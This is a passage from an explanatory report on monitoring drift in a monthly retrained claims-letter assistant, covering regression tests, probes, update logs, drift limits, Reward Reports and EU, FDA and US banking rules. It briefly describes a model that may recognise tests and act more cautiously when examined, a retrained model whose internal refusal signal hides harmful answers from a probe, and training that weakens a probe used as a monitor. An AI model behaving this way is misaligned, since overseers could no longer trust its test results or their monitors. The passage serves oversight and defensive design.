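
Comparing each version with the last is still useful because it catches sudden failures and shows which round caused them. But only comparison with the original reliably detects the slow rise. Even with a larger test, the insurer would still need to compare with the original if it tolerates a small increase each time.

Giving both versions the same claims reduces the number of claims needed. Suppose the new version starts to agree on 7% of the claims and stops agreeing on 2%. The net rise is still five points, but about 280 claims would be enough to detect it. Getting results for individual handlers would take far more drafts. Testing 690 claims with each of 50 handlers' names and writing styles means 34,500 drafts per version, so the insurer would probably need an automated judge, and would have to use the same one every time.

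The test claims must stay out of the training data, because repeated testing could teach the model to pass the test if the answers got in. They should also look like ordinary files. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay warns that a model that keeps learning might come to recognise formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously when it sees them. When the policy changes, the insurer has to update the correct answers and rescore the original model, or the comparison will count compliance with the new policy as drift.

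If a bad version gets through, the insurer can restore an earlier one, provided it has kept the weights. It should also set aside the letters that the bad version helped to write, which would number about 6,000 after four weeks in service, because leaving them in the collection could teach the next version the same habit. Rollback loses any real improvements and leaves handlers' new habits in place.

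### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests cover only a tiny share of the requests a model might receive. The Oxford Martin essay therefore proposes also checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features of a model produced refusals, a developer could check those features after every batch of updates. Such checks might also give an early warning if a mechanism weakened before the model's behaviour changed.

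The essay acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. Researchers have mostly developed their methods on fixed models, and a feature they find in one version may move or change its role in the next.

Probes can detect signs of agreement inside a model, and Papadatos and Freedman used one in their experiments. But the model that Guo and colleagues retrained kept its internal signal to refuse even when it answered harmful requests, so a monitor that checked only for that signal would have missed the problem.

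To monitor a disposition such as harshness towards claimants, the insurer would first have to find a reliable internal sign of it, and nobody seems to have done this for a claims assistant. It would also need access to the model's internal activity, which a supplier may not give it. And if it used the same probe to set the agreement penalty and to monitor the result, training could weaken the connection between the probe and real agreement, making the monitor less reliable. For now, internal monitoring can only supplement a behavioural test.

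### Logs, limits and Reward Reports

An update log would record which letters each round used, which assistant version drafted them, how the team filtered them, which model the training started from and who approved the release. Without one, the insurer couldn't tell which 6,000 letters to set aside after a rollback. The Oxford Martin essay proposes such logs for models that learn while in use. The logs don't themselves prevent drift. They also contain records about staff, so the insurer would have to restrict access.

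The same essay proposes drift limits, which would trigger a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from the version that testers examined. Their effect depends heavily on how that distance is measured. Suppose claims for ambiguous leaks account for 2% of the insurer's letters, and the assistant goes from refusing 20% of those claims to refusing 80%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 0.83 for those claims but 0.017 when averaged over all letters. If the assistant also began opening 90% of its letters with "Hello" instead of 50%, that would add 0.37 to the average.

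By this measure, the new greeting counts 22 times as much as the new refusals. A useful limit would instead cap how far specific decisions can move from the original model's, for example in the refusal rate on a fixed set of leak claims. The insurer would also need to decide in advance what happens when a version crosses the limit. Otherwise managers could raise the limit whenever it became inconvenient.

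The essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Freezing the original weights and training a small added set is a crude version of this, but it didn't reliably protect refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The essay doesn't describe any of its proposals as fully developed.

Logs and limits show what changed, but not why the organisation chose to reward one thing and ignore another. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, called a Reward Report, to explain such choices. It would describe what feedback a system uses, which measures of performance the designers considered, and why they thought their choices were appropriate. It would also state when the designers must revise it, for example after an evaluation finds unexpected behaviour.

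Gilbert and colleagues were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, but they argue that a company that repeatedly retrains an ordinary model is doing something similar, with people making some of the decisions an algorithm would otherwise make. In both cases, many of the risks come from how the designers define the task, and testing individual outputs afterwards may not reveal those risks.

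For the claims assistant, the report might define a good example as a letter that a handler sent with little change. It would then have to mention that handlers have a closure target and that the log omits phone calls. It could require a new review if refusals on the fixed set of claims rose five points above the original level. Writing this down might lead someone to notice that the insurer is training on its own closure target, and it would give an outside auditor something specific to dispute.

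The paper recommends these reports to help outsiders, including trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups, oversee systems in safety-critical settings. It doesn't test whether the reports change what companies do. An organisation could easily fill one in after making its decisions and never consult it again.

### What the rules require, and of whom

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act directly addresses feedback loops, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers of these systems, broadly the companies that develop them or have them developed and supply them under their own name, must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such loop with suitable measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these loops as one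 cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use no longer resembles its training data.

This duty doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the wording on feedback loops. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates and a broader requirement that high-risk systems stay accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle.

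It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as continued learning. The European Commission's text of Recital 128 describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording fits a model that updates itself in use better than one that a data team retrains, tests and releases. If monthly retraining falls outside the description, the special duty on feedback loops and the exemption for planned learning might not apply.

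Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes to a high-risk system from a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But providers can choose how broadly to define the changes they expect, and a broad definition could allow more drift.

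Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the tool's performance across demographic groups may change. It is unclear whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. Schnurr lists further training on new human feedback among the changes that can alter a system's risks. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

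A system can also get worse when nobody has modified it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's tool for predicting surgical risk gets an update that improves its accuracy. A second tool uses those predictions to decide when to alert ward staff, and it may perform worse because its inputs have changed. The insurer would face the same problem if it retrained a fraud-scoring model whose output the claims assistant uses, so it should also repeat the assistant's tests when connected systems change.

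A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider of the modified system, with all the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give reasonable access for testing. Different rules cover the underlying general-purpose model. Fine-tuning that uses less than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model normally doesn't make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply.

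Even if the insurer operated in the EU, the Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply to it. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not letters about leaking pipes. Using the log of edits to evaluate handlers could count as high-risk, because the list also covers employment.

One new provision could still help the insurer test its assistant. The amendment lets providers and deployers of other AI systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for certain harmful biases, explicitly including cases where outputs influence later inputs. The check is optional, must be strictly necessary, and is subject to strict safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor performance after release. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu presents this monitoring as a way to deal more quickly with risks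 from systems that keep learning. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring, with a voluntary template.

US rules on medical devices take a similar approach to planned changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is for manufacturers of devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects might be. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the first final version, from December 2024, and notes that such plans may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. The current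 version, from August 2025, consists of recommendations and doesn't cover office assistants.

Such a plan can state what must stay the same, even though nobody can list the unwanted changes in it. The insurer could do this by letting each retraining round change tone and policy terms, while requiring the refusal rate on a fixed set of claims to stay within three percentage points of its original level.

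Banks have the longest tradition of checking models, but the newest US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models, as too new and fast-changing. Three federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that it covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it.

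The guidance therefore covers the statistical model a large bank might use to score a loan application, but does not address the AI assistant that drafts the refusal letter. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.
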